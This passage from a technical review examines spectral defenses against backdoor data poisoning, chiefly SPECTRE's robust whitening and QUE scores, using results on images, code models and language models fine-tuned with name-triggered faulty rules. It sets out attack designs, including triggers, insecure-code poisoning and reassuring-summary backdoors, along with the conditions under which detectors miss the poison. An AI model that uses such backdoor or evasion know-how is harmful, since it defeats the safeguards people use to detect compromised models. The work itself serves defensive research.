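The table covers only three attacks, with one trained network for each, which is too few to show whether α = 4 is better than 2 or 8. For an attack with two triggers and 250 poisons, the table shows 30 poisons left at α = 4, but the paper's main results show 13. Differences of this size between neighboring values of α may therefore depend on other settings, such as the number of dimensions kept. The failures at the two extremes are larger, and the geometry of the poisoned samples explains them.

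## The SPECTRE defense and its results

SPECTRE combines the robust covariance filter with the quantum-entropy score. Hayase and colleagues added a step that reduces the dimension first, and a rule that chooses the number of dimensions and the label to examine. They assume the attacker knows the network's architecture and training method and can add samples to the training set, but doesn't train the network.

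### The procedure

The defender supplies ε, an upper bound on the ratio of poisoned samples to the n clean samples with the target label. The defense then runs as follows.

1. Train the network on the suspect data, and record a hidden layer's representation of every training sample.
2. Choose the label to examine and the number of dimensions k, using the rule described below.
3. Take the samples with that label, subtract their mean, and project them onto their k leading principal directions.
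4. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean samples in these k dimensions with the robust filter.
5. Whiten all the samples with these estimates.
6. Compute the QUE score of every sample, with α = 4.
7. Remove the 1.5εn samples with the highest scores, and retrain the network from scratch on the rest.

The CIFAR-10 experiments use a 32-layer ResNet. Hayase and colleagues examine a layer that outputs 64 feature maps of 8 × 8 values, which gives the 4,096 dimensions used in earlier examples.

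Step 3 computes the principal directions from data that still contains the poison, so it is not robust. Hayase and colleagues tried replacing it with a robust version of PCA. They also tried splitting the samples in half and projecting each half onto directions computed from the other, which prevents the directions from fitting chance features of the samples being scored. Neither change improved the results.

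### How many dimensions to keep

If k is too small, step 3 discards the direction that separates the poison from the clean data, and later steps cannot recover it. Weaker poison ranks lower in the spectrum, so keeping its direction requires a larger k. In the 1/j example, 125 poisons displaced along the 50th clean direction produce the ninth-largest eigenvalue, so nine dimensions are enough in principle. With 25 poisons, the eigenvalue falls to about 25th place, and the defender needs at least 25 dimensions.

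If k is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. The filter compares the variances of quadratic polynomials, and the number of quadratic terms grows as k². With 2,562 pairs of samples, chance alone would produce a largest variance of 2.9 times the Gaussian value for k = 50 and 5.8 times for k = 100, by the same rough calculation as before. Hayase and colleagues instead emphasize the heavy tails of clean data in the lower principal directions, a problem that also gets worse as k grows.

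No single k avoids both failures. The defense needs k to be at least 85 against an attack with two one-pixel triggers and 31 poisoned pictures, but at most 55 against an attack with 500 poisoned pictures made by a generative network. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* reports a similar pattern for the PCA defense on models of program code, where the defense needs many eigenvectors at low poisoning rates and few at high rates.

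The defender can't measure directly which k removes the most poison, so SPECTRE uses a substitute. For each k up to some maximum, it

- runs steps 3 to 6 and sets aside the 1.5εn highest-scoring samples,
- computes the ordinary covariance of the remaining samples in the k dimensions,
- whitens all the samples with that covariance, including those it set aside, and
- computes the mean QUE score of all the samples.

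It then keeps the k with the highest mean score. If the samples set aside include the poison, the covariance of the remaining samples is close to the clean one, and the poison stands out strongly when those samples are added back. If the procedure misses the poison, the covariance still includes the poison's variance, and whitening hides the poison.

A short calculation shows how the mean score depends on k. Suppose the procedure has set aside all the poison, and the poison adds variance q along one direction after whitening. SPECTRE gives that direction 55 times the weight of each of the other k − 1, so the mean score is

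(55(1 + q) + k − 1)/(k + 54) = 1 + 55q/(k + 54).

This decreases with k, so the rule tends to select the smallest k that still includes the poison's direction. In the 1/j example with 125 poisons, q is 5. If we ignore sampling error, the mean score is close to 1 for k up to 8, jumps to 5.4 at k = 9, and falls to 3.4 at k = 60 and 2.8 at k = 100. Selecting a small k is useful because the covariance estimate is more accurate when k is small.

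A weak attack gives the rule less signal. Even with no poison, removing the most extreme samples makes the remaining covariance a little too small. For example, removing the outermost 3.7% of a Gaussian along one direction gives the full data a variance of 1.24 there after whitening. The effect is larger with heavy tails. In the earlier Laplace example, trimming 5% of the samples produced a variance of 1.65, which could raise the mean score to about 1.5 at k = 20. For the attack with 31 poisons, Hayase and colleagues plot mean scores between about 1.2 and 1.6, so a heavy-tailed clean direction could plausibly cause the rule to give a wrong result in an attack of that size.

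SPECTRE worked well in its paper's tests. The table gives the share of poison it removed with each way of choosing k. One of these uses the best k for each attack, which a defender could find only by knowing which samples are poisoned.

| Choice of k | Mean share of poison removed | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest mean QUE score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
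| Best k for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The worst-case gain matters more than the mean gain because a defender can't choose the attack. BackdoorBench's public reimplementation of the defense, *detection_pretrain.spectre*, also tries several values of k and keeps the best.

### Finding the poisoned label

SPECTRE uses the same score to identify the target label. It repeats the search over k for every label and picks the combination of label and k with the highest mean QUE score. It then removes samples only from that label.

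Hayase and colleagues ran this test on every attack whose backdoor worked on more than 33% of triggered test pictures. It picked the correct label every time, but the margin varied greatly. Their plots show mean scores for the target label on the order of 100 when a generative network made 500 poisoned pictures, but only around 3 for an attack with three one-pixel triggers and 125 poisoned pictures.

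The search takes a fair amount of computation. With ten labels and k up to 100, the range plotted in the paper, it requires a thousand runs of the robust filter. All the defenses in the paper together took about 200 CPU-core hours, compared with 100 GPU-hours for training the networks.

Wang and colleagues use a related rule in federated learning. For each label, they compare the scores of suspected outliers with those of the other clients, and they keep a shortlist of labels. In tests on handwritten characters with 30% malicious clients, the shortlist included the true target in all 20 runs whenever the defender could rule out at least one of the ten labels in advance, and somewhat less often when the defender could rule out none.

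The rule only compares labels with one another, so it always picks one. On a clean dataset, step 7 would therefore remove 1.5εn clean samples with that label.

### Pixel attacks

In the main experiments, the attacker changes one pixel in pictures of trucks and adds them to the training set labeled as deer. Training shifts and flips the pictures at random, so the altered pixel can end up in any of 162 places, about 16% of the image. With two or three triggers, each poisoned training picture has only one of the altered pixels, but the attacker applies all of them to each test picture. This spreads the poison's variance over several directions during training without weakening the attack much.

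Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the PCA defense and with a clustering defense that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018. The clustering defense reduces the dimension with PCA and divides the samples into two clusters. Hayase and colleagues helped this defense by identifying the cluster with the higher share of poison, then removed random samples from that cluster. Every defense removed 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered test pictures that the network assigns to the target label.

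| Triggers | Poisons | Removed by PCA | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE | Backdoor accuracy, no defense | After PCA | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 172 | 186 | 495 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 250 | 9 | 35 | 237 | 88.8% | 81.7% | 0.2% |
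| 2 | 125 | 0 | 6 | 118 | 10.6% | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 0 | 35 | 241 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 0 | 4 | 122 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poison in every row and eliminated the backdoor each time. Accuracy on clean test pictures stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%, so losing some clean samples did little harm.

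The PCA defense succeeded only against 500 poisons with a single trigger. Random removal would catch about 68 of 500 poisons, 18 of 250 and 5 of 125, and the PCA defense caught fewer than that in five of the nine rows.

The backdoor accuracies in the PCA column vary a lot between training runs. With one trigger and 125 poisons, the PCA defense removed no poison, yet backdoor accuracy rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Hayase and colleagues attribute this rise to the removal of clean samples, but removing 187 clean samples only increases the poison share from 2.4% to 2.5%. With three triggers and 125 poisons, the defense again removed no poison, but accuracy fell by 27 points. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. The numbers of poisons removed are better evidence than small differences in backdoor accuracy, though a fall to zero in all nine rows is hard to explain by chance.

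SPECTRE also fails when there are too few poisons. It removed 30 of 31 poisons with one trigger and 25 of 31 with two, but none of 31 with three triggers and none in any attack with 15 poisons. In the pixel attacks where it found nothing, the backdoor worked on at most 0.1% of test pictures even without a defense. The network probably hadn't learned the trigger, so the poisoned representations would have had no common displacement to detect. These poisons are harmless to that network, but they remain in the dataset, and another network trained on it might learn from them.

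### Why the PCA defense did better in its original tests

Tran and colleagues got much better results with the PCA defense on the same image set and a similar ResNet. Across 18 attacks with 250 poisons each, the defense left about 6 poisons on average and at most 57, compared with 147 of 250 in the one-trigger attack above.

Part of the difference may come from the triggers, because some of Tran and colleagues' attacks used small X- or L-shaped marks instead of a single pixel. The choice of labels also matters. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on nine other pairs of labels, with 500 poisons each time, the PCA defense removed between 195 and 491 of them. The original tests covered eight pairs, which didn't include truck and deer.

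Detection can also fail when the poison share is high. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) measured how well the PCA score ranks poisoned CIFAR-10 images above clean ones. The ROCAUC was 0.934 when poison made up 1% of the whole dataset (9% of the target class), 0.811 at 5% (33% of the class) and 0.545 at 10% (50% of the class).

The formula for the mixture explains the decline. The clean group's mean lies ρ|Δ| from the overall mean, and the poisoned group's lies (1 − ρ)|Δ| away on the other side. At a poison share of 50% these distances are equal, so a score based on squared distance from the mean can't separate the groups, even if the top eigenvector points along the line between their means. SPECTRE's robust mean should avoid this at moderate shares, but no robust estimator can identify which half of an evenly divided class is clean. Hayase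 and colleagues tested poison shares of at most 9%.

### Periodic and label-consistent attacks

The periodic attack adds a faint wave with a period of four pixels to the whole picture. In the version with two triggers, some poisoned pictures contain horizontal waves and others contain vertical ones, and the attacker combines both at test time. With 125 to 500 poisoned pictures and no defense, backdoor accuracy was between 88% and nearly 100%. SPECTRE removed at least 98% of the poisoned pictures in each of these six attacks and brought backdoor accuracy below 0.5%.

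The PCA defense failed in all six. With one wave it removed 19 of 500 poisons, well below the 68 expected from random removal, and with two waves it removed 176. Splitting the pixel trigger, by contrast, made the poison harder for the PCA defense to find. The number of triggers alone therefore doesn't determine how hard an attack is to detect, presumably because the poison's position relative to the clean principal directions also matters.

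Label-consistent attacks are clean-label attacks, so a person who checks the pictures against their labels finds nothing wrong. The attacker takes real pictures of deer, makes them harder to classify, and adds a 3 × 3 black-and-white patch in each corner. Because the deer are hard to recognize, the network learns to rely on the patch. Hayase and colleagues tested three ways of making the pictures harder to classify. Two use adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to mislead a classifier. One limits the overall size of the change (its ℓ₂ norm), and the other limits the change to any single pixel value (its ℓ∞ norm). The third uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to blend the picture with one from another class.

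SPECTRE removed every poison in all attacks that used 62 or more. The PCA defense also removed every poison in all attacks that used 500, and in those that used 250 made with adversarial perturbations. But with 125 poisons, it removed only one in the ℓ₂ attack and none in the ℓ∞ attack.

We would expect this sudden drop from the spectral theory, because halving the number of poisoned examples halves their added variance, which can be enough to switch the top eigenvector to a clean direction. With fewer poisoned examples to learn from, the network may also separate them less from the clean data, which would make the drop steeper.

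For these attacks, Hayase and colleagues counted the poisons removed but didn't retrain the network. Where SPECTRE removed every poison, the lack of retraining makes little difference, because the remaining training data doesn't contain the trigger.

### Removing one component at a time

Hayase and colleagues also ran SPECTRE without whitening, and with ordinary whitening, which uses the covariance of all the samples, including the poisoned ones. Comparing these versions with the PCA defense shows how much each part of SPECTRE contributes.

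| Attack | Poisons | PCA defense | QUE score, no whitening | QUE score, ordinary whitening | QUE score, robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One wave | 500 | 19 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
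| Two waves | 500 | 176 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two waves | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Label-consistent, ℓ₂ | 125 | 1 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Label-consistent, GAN | 250 | 47 | 246 | 239 | 250 |
| Label-consistent, GAN | 125 | 28 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

For some of the same attacks, the last column differs from the main results by a few poisons (for example, 124 here and 122 above for the attack with one pixel and 125 poisons), so differences of this size are not meaningful.

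Without whitening, the QUE score usually does no better than the PCA defense. The exceptions are the GAN attacks and the attack with two waves and 500 poisons. In these cases the poison must have been visible among the leading directions before whitening, though not along the first alone. When the poison is in a low-variance direction, combining the leading directions in a better way doesn't help.

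Ordinary whitening helps in most of the other cases, despite masking. We can roughly check the masking formula on the one-pixel attack with 125 poisons if we assume that the QUE score after ordinary whitening behaves roughly like squared length. Catching 51 of the 125 poisons then implies that the clean and poisoned means are about 6 standard deviations apart if k = 50, or about 8 if k = 100. At either distance, scoring along the correct direction should catch nearly all the poison, and SPECTRE caught 124 with robust whitening. The improvement from 0 to 51 to 124 is therefore about what the theory gives for a single plausible separation.

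The same formula does much worse for the one-pixel attack with 500 poisons. If the two groups had equal covariances, ordinary whitening would reduce the squared distance between their means to at most 12, however far apart they were. With k = 50, squared length would then catch about a third of the poisons, but the defense caught 471 of 500. The formula could match that only if k were below about 10. More likely, the poisons also vary more than clean samples along many directions, and each such direction adds to a poisoned sample's length. Hayase and colleagues observed this extra variation in this attack after robust whitening.

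Masking can also make ordinary whitening worse than no whitening. With two waves and 500 poisons, ordinary whitening lowered the number of poisons removed from 457 to 407, while robust whitening raised it to 493.

The full defense is often unnecessary against label-consistent attacks. With 250 or 500 poisons from the ℓ₂ attack, even the PCA defense removed them all. With 125, ordinary whitening was enough for both the ℓ₂ and the GAN attack. The four corner patches are a much larger trigger than one pixel, so the network may separate these poisons further from the clean data. The evidence for robust whitening therefore comes mainly from the pixel and periodic attacks, where using it meant removing nearly all of the poison rather than only some.

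### Label pairs on which SPECTRE fails

The results so far all use deer as the target label, and the pixel attacks all use trucks as the source. Hayase and colleagues then repeated the pixel attack on nine other pairs of labels. With a single trigger, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of 500 poisons and at least 118 of 125 for every pair. With three triggers, the results were much less consistent.

| Source and target | Removed, of 500 | Backdoor accuracy after retraining | Removed, of 125 | Backdoor accuracy after retraining |
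|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane as truck | 374 | 57.6% | 47 | 2.5% |
| Automobile as horse | 498 | 0.0% | 122 | 0.1% |
| Bird as dog | 375 | 9.9% | 27 | 19.6% |
| Cat as ship | 482 | 0.4% | 113 | 0.5% |
| Deer as automobile | 461 | 0.7% | 0 | 34.6% |
| Dog as cat | 400 | 14.6% | 1 | 66.8% |
| Frog as bird | 300 | 4.8% | 0 | 21.1% |
| Horse as airplane | 489 | 1.8% | 108 | 1.4% |
| Ship as frog | 428 | 0.6% | 119 | 0.2% |

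In three of the nine pairs, SPECTRE removed at most one of the 125 poisons, fewer than the four or five that random removal would catch. Without a defense, the backdoor accuracies for these pairs were 53.6% (deer), 53.3% (dog) and 20.8% (frog), so two of the three attacks were reasonably successful. Across all nine pairs, SPECTRE removed 48% of the poisons in the attacks that used 125 and 85% in the attacks that used 500. The PCA defense did worse, removing at most 6 of the 125 poisons for any pair.

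Even a network trained on clean data sometimes confuses similar animals, so a successful defense won't necessarily bring backdoor accuracy to zero for every pair. Tran and colleagues found that such a network assigned about 8% of the triggered pictures to the target label in one of their attacks. With dogs labeled as cats and a single trigger, SPECTRE removed 495 of 500 poisons, and 7.2% of the triggered pictures were still classified as cats, probably because of ordinary confusion. Ordinary confusion can't explain the 57.6% for airplanes labeled as trucks, where SPECTRE missed 126 poisons, enough to keep the backdoor working.

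According to the paper's abstract, SPECTRE can "completely remove backdoors whenever the benchmark backdoor attacks are successful". This is true in the main experiments, but these results show that it isn't true in general.

Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the failed cases the representations of clean and poisoned samples merge before the layer they examine, so little separation remains there. This is plausible, but they don't test it. If they are right, the same defense applied to an earlier layer should find the poison.

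Two simpler explanations don't fit the data well. The first is that 125 poisons split three ways leave too few examples of each trigger, but SPECTRE found 122 of 125 with trucks labeled as deer, and 30 of 31 when the poisons shared a single trigger. The second is that the network hardly responds to the pixels one at a time, which is how they appear in training. But a single pixel worked on 22% of test pictures with dogs labeled as cats, where SPECTRE found one poison, and on only 13% with cats labeled as ships, where it found 113.

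The failures could also come from the rule for choosing k. The comparison of rules above can't include these failures, because even its worst case removed 87.1% of the poison. Trying every k on the failed pairs would show whether the poison is detectable in the chosen layer at all.

### What the defender must know in advance

SPECTRE needs ε as an input, and the value affects the robust filter, the choice of k and label, and the final removal. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) lists this requirement as a practical weakness of both SPECTRE and the PCA defense, since defenders rarely know how much poison to expect.

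Hayase and colleagues tested how much the final removal depends on ε by varying the number of samples removed in three pixel attacks, from zero to twice the number of poisons. The share of poison removed changed little after the defense had removed as many samples as there were poisons, so the factor of 1.5 leaves some room for error. This test doesn't show what happens when the filter and the rule for k also use a wrong ε.

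Underestimating the number of poisoned samples is more dangerous than overestimating it. A defender who expects 125 poisons and faces 500 removes only 187 samples, which leaves at least 313 poisons. Just 62 were enough to give the one-pixel attack a backdoor accuracy of 33%. A defender who guesses too high mostly loses clean data. With ε = 10%, the defense discards 750 samples from one class, however many of them are poisoned.

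The evidence is also narrow. Hayase and colleagues trained one network on each poisoned dataset and, for the pixel and periodic attacks, retrained once after each defense. The label pairs show that a small change in the attack can completely change the results, and single runs can't separate this from chance. The theorem by Wang and colleagues doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it assumes Gaussian representations and needs far more data. For k = 50 and a poison share of 2.4%, it would need about 170 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the class has about 5,000.

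All of these experiments used CIFAR-10, which has small images and 5,000 clean samples per class. In a recent comparison in *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave SPECTRE the correct target label and number of poisons. It detected 86% of the poison on CIFAR-10, averaged over twelve attacks, but only about 66% on two image datasets with more classes.

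## Tests beyond the original experiments

Other researchers have tested SPECTRE on their own attacks, where its average detection rate ranges from about 66% to about 98%. The rate depends heavily on how many clean samples each class contains, and probably also on what fraction of the class is poisoned.

### Other image attacks and datasets

SPECTRE does best on attacks similar to those in its own paper. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tests it on three CIFAR-10 attacks with 500 poisons each. SPECTRE removed 488 poisons with a BadNets patch, 492 with a faint second picture blended in, and 489 with an added wave pattern. A filter based on the network's predictions removed between 455 and 483. Combining the two methods over several rounds removed 499 or all 500, so they must mostly miss different poisons.

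SPECTRE usually removes 1.5 times as many samples as there are poisons. At that setting, catching 488 of 500 poisons also means discarding 262 clean images. That is a false-positive rate of about 5% within the target class but only 0.5% over the whole dataset, so two published rates are comparable only if both are computed over the target class or both over the whole dataset.

Yang and colleagues found the drop to 66% in their comparison on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Both datasets have 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the robust filter has only about 250 pairs of clean samples. If the defender keeps 50 dimensions, the same rough calculation as before shows that chance alone produces a quadratic polynomial with 10.6 times its Gaussian variance, compared with 2.9 times for a CIFAR-10 class. To reduce the ratio to 2.9, the defender would have to keep only about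 15 dimensions, which is too few to detect weak poison.

The poison share within the target class can also cause problems. At 1% of the whole dataset, a CIFAR-10 attack adds 500 poisons to 5,000 clean pictures. On CIFAR-100, the same rate adds 500 poisons to 500 clean pictures, and on Tiny ImageNet it adds 1,000. SPECTRE's rule would then discard all 1,500 pictures in the Tiny ImageNet class. Some evaluations use much higher rates. For example, *FLARE* (2024) uses 10% to make sure that the attacks succeed, which would make a Tiny ImageNet target class about 95% poison. No robust estimator can recover the clean covariance from such a class, so a low detection rate at these settings is weak evidence about how well a method detects rare poison.

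In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, the PCA score's performance declined less on chest X-rays than on CIFAR-10. Its ROCAUC on the X-rays fell from 0.986 at 1% poison to 0.894 at 10%, while on CIFAR-10 it fell almost to chance. This may be because the X-rays have only two labels, and with fewer classes, the same percentage of poison is a smaller share of the target class.

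Clean reference data seems to solve most of the problem on these benchmarks. Yang and colleagues' detector, SCR, uses such data. With a ResNet-18 network, it found 99.7% of the poison on CIFAR-10 with a false-positive rate of 1.96%, and at least 99.8% on the other two datasets with false-positive rates below 0.5%. On three other architectures, it found at least 98.9%. After removal and retraining, the backdoors worked on fewer than 1% of triggered pictures on average, compared with roughly 60% or more when the same number of samples was removed at random from each class. So the poison that SPECTRE missed was probably detectable with better information about the clean data.

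Most of these attacks use the same trigger in many pictures. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many older data-cleaning methods work against reusable patches but work poorly when the trigger is different for every picture. Spectral detectors look for a shift of the representations in a common direction, which such triggers need not cause.

### One covariance for all classes

A defender with small classes can estimate the covariance from more samples by pooling the classes. SCAn, a detector that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats each representation as its class mean plus variation whose covariance is the same in every class. For each class, it tests whether two groups with this covariance fit the data much better than one. It flags a class if the improvement is unusually large compared with the other classes. Measuring distances with the shared covariance is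 equivalent to whitening with it.

The formula for trusted data gives a rough estimate of how much pooling could help. If a defender whitens the poisoned CIFAR-10 class with the pooled covariance of the other nine classes, which a single-target attack leaves clean, the covariance comes from 45,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions. The 250 poisons then produce an outlier if they are 4.9 clean standard deviations away, compared with 4.4 for the exact covariance and 14.8 for 5,000 trusted pictures of the same class. The gain is larger on CIFAR-100, where one class has only 500 pictures and the other 99 have 49,500 in total.

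However, this only works if deer pictures vary in the same directions as truck pictures, and by similar amounts. In the CIFAR-10 example, a clean class with more than about 2.1 times the pooled variance along some direction would produce an outlier even without poison. Comparing classes with one another, as SCAn does, gives some protection if all the classes deviate from the pooled covariance to a similar degree, but it doesn't help if a single clean class is unusually varied.

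### Language models that answer by a faulty rule

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran the most detailed test of QUE scores on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They tried to detect when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, rather than to detect poisoned data. Paul Christiano proposed this problem, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. The hope is that a defender could use a model's internal activity to flag suspicious behavior without knowing in advance what causes it.

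Two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were fine-tuned on yes-or-no questions about topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. Each question mentions a person by name. The models learn to answer correctly when the name is one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule, which sometimes gives the right answer anyway, when it is one of 16 "Bob-like" names. An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by recognizing a name.

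The trusted data consists of Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the names. The test data mixes Alice-like and Bob-like prompts from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names from each group. The detector therefore has to find the anomalies even though the test questions are harder and the names are new.

To compute the QUE score, Johnston and colleagues whitened the test representations with the covariance of the trusted ones. They then scored each sample by its distance from the trusted mean, giving more weight to directions in which the test data had excess variance. This reverses two of SPECTRE's assumptions.

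SPECTRE assumes that the defender has no trusted data. Here the defender has some, so masking is not a problem and the defender does not need a robust estimate.

SPECTRE also assumes that anomalous samples are rare, but here they are common, which makes them easier to find. If half the samples are anomalous, ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.25, so the same separation adds about ten times as much variance as with 125 poisons among 5,125 samples. Measuring from the trusted mean also avoids the PCA defense's failure on an even mixture. A good result here is therefore only weak evidence that QUE scores would find a few poisons in a large dataset.

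The table gives the ROCAUC of the QUE score after combining the scores from all layers.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
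| Natural language inference | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.637 | 0.386 |
| Mean | 0.936 | 0.791 |

On Mistral, the QUE score was clearly the best method. Among the other methods, the best that also used the test data had a mean of 0.828, and the best that used only trusted data had a mean of 0.852. On Llama the lead was small, at 0.791 against 0.762. The Llama mean combines perfect detection on arithmetic with an average of only 0.58 on everything else.

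The gap between the models is partly due to Llama never properly learning the faulty rule for hemispheres, natural language inference and SciQ, which left little to detect. Without those three, Llama's mean would be 0.90. But on city populations, Llama did learn to treat the two groups of names differently, and the detector still did little better than chance.

SciQ shows how a mismatch between trusted and test data can mislead a whitening detector. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for more than 99% of the test questions. Any direction that encodes the answer therefore separates the trusted data from the test data, normal and anomalous alike. On Llama, the detector scored below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank normal samples as more anomalous than the real anomalies.

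The detector may also respond more to the name than to the faulty rule. Mistral barely learned the rule for modular addition, yet detection was perfect. On questions where both rules give the same answer, the mean for Mistral was still 0.926. Responding to the name could help a defender look for triggers, because a trigger is also a feature of the input, but it is less useful for finding out whether the model is reasoning badly.

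There were also few trusted samples relative to the dimension. Johnston and colleagues had to project the data onto the span of the trusted samples before applying a related method. Whitening has the same problem, and the theory for trusted data doesn't cover this case, so it doesn't show how well the score should have done.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, described the work in two progress updates. The first covers Mistral and includes plots of its representations for the population questions. In a middle layer, the top principal direction separates normal from anomalous samples, and the second direction separates the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones. A shift between trusted and test data can therefore be nearly as prominent as the anomaly.

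EleutherAI's second update is much less optimistic. The group developed its methods on Mistral and held out Llama, so Llama was a fairer test. The group called the results "discouraging" and gave detection work a lower priority. It concluded that a model can develop behavior that matters in practice but that these methods don't reliably detect. Representing the data with a sparse autoencoder or a normalizing flow (a learned transformation to a simple distribution) worked about as well as using Mahalanobis distance on the raw representations.

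EleutherAI found that the best predictor of a detector's success was the separation between the two groups, measured as the squared distance between their means divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. For a whitening detector, the squared Mahalanobis distance s would probably be a better predictor, because a few leading directions account for most of the total variance.

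### Code models

Studies of code models have mostly used the PCA defense without whitening, and they often find that the top principal direction is not the useful one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tests the defense on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two models that summarize program code. The attacker wants the model to produce a fixed, reassuring summary whenever the code contains a trigger. The defense scores samples along the top k principal directions instead of one, and the main measure is how often the attack still works after retraining.

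| Poison in the dataset | Attack success, 1 to 3 directions | Attack success, 10 to 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The effect at 1% is very large, as we would expect if weak poison lies well below the top of the spectrum. The study also recommends using few directions at higher rates, but the evidence for this is weak because the differences at 5% and 10% are small and the confidence intervals (±6 to 12 points) overlap.

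A smaller test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, used a 1% poisoning rate. Raising the number of directions from 10 to 50 halved the attack's success rate for two kinds of trigger but left it at 100% for the third, a fixed piece of inserted code.

The same study found that the share of poison removed poorly predicts whether the backdoor survives. Over all settings, its rank correlation with the defense's success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. This makes sense if a backdoor needs a certain number of poisons rather than a certain percentage. Removing 90% of 5,000 poisons leaves 500, which may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

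Whitening cannot help if the poison doesn't change the representation. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied an attack without a trigger. The training data pairs descriptions of programming tasks with code, and the attacker replaces some of the safe code with insecure code that does the same job. The PCA defense performed poorly on all three models. In the best case, with 240 of the 1,200 samples poisoned, it flagged about 120 samples and half of them were poisoned, so it missed three quarters of the poison. On CodeBERT it found about 5 of the 240 poisoned samples, when random flagging would have found about 24.

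The choice of representation probably explains much of this. Improta used the output of the encoder, which reads the task description, and the attacker leaves that description unchanged. The encoder outputs for clean and poisoned samples can differ only because the attacker chose certain kinds of task, so Δ is likely to be small however the defender rescales the data. A representation that also depends on the code might separate them better.

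Searching the code itself for insecure patterns with Semgrep worked better than any method based on representations. With 5% of the samples poisoned, Semgrep found 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. With 20% poisoned, it found 149 of 240 and wrongly flagged 38. Semgrep is still far from reliable here, and it only works when the malicious content matches a known pattern.

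### Detection without representation statistics

Attacks designed to reduce the separation between clean and poisoned representations have defeated detectors of this kind. This is one reason Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) do not use representations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Their method examines inputs to a trained model and needs a small set of trusted samples.

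1. Create many slightly altered copies of the model by making small random changes to its weights.
2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted sample, and the loss on the new input with the original model's prediction as the label.
3. Compute how strongly the losses on the new input correlate with those on the trusted samples, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

The idea is that the same weight changes will affect two inputs that rely on the same internal mechanism. A triggered input relies on the backdoor instead, so its loss varies more independently.

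On language models with a simple text trigger, Mahalanobis distance was nearly as good as the new method once the backdoor was well established. Its ROCAUC was 0.943 on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.973 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.000 and 0.992 for the new method. When the trigger was a fact that the model had to infer from a short biography, Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.554 and the new method 0.982. Keenan and colleagues did not test QUE scores, which did better than Mahalanobis distance in Johnston and colleagues' experiments, so the new method's advantage over the best whitening detector could be smaller.

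For images, Keenan and colleagues used the BackdoorBench collection and rated each defense on a scale where 0.5 means it achieved nothing and 1 means it eliminated a fully effective backdoor without reducing accuracy. With 5% poison, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defense averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poison, the averages were only 0.63 and 0.59, though this may partly be because the backdoors were weaker. These ratings are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest rating, which a defender could not do without knowing which inputs carry a trigger.

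The method needs many evaluations of the model per input, whereas a representation detector usually needs one. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a representation detector first and using the method only on the inputs it flags. But the detector's cut-off would have to be low, because the method would never check the inputs the detector missed.

### A fixed number of poisons in a growing dataset

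All of these tests use datasets that are tiny compared with the training data of a large language model. The theory of whitening gives an estimate of what happens as the dataset grows. After exact whitening, b poisons among n samples add a variance of about bs/n, which has to exceed √(d/n) to produce an outlier. Multiplied by n, this is the earlier condition

b·s > √(dn).

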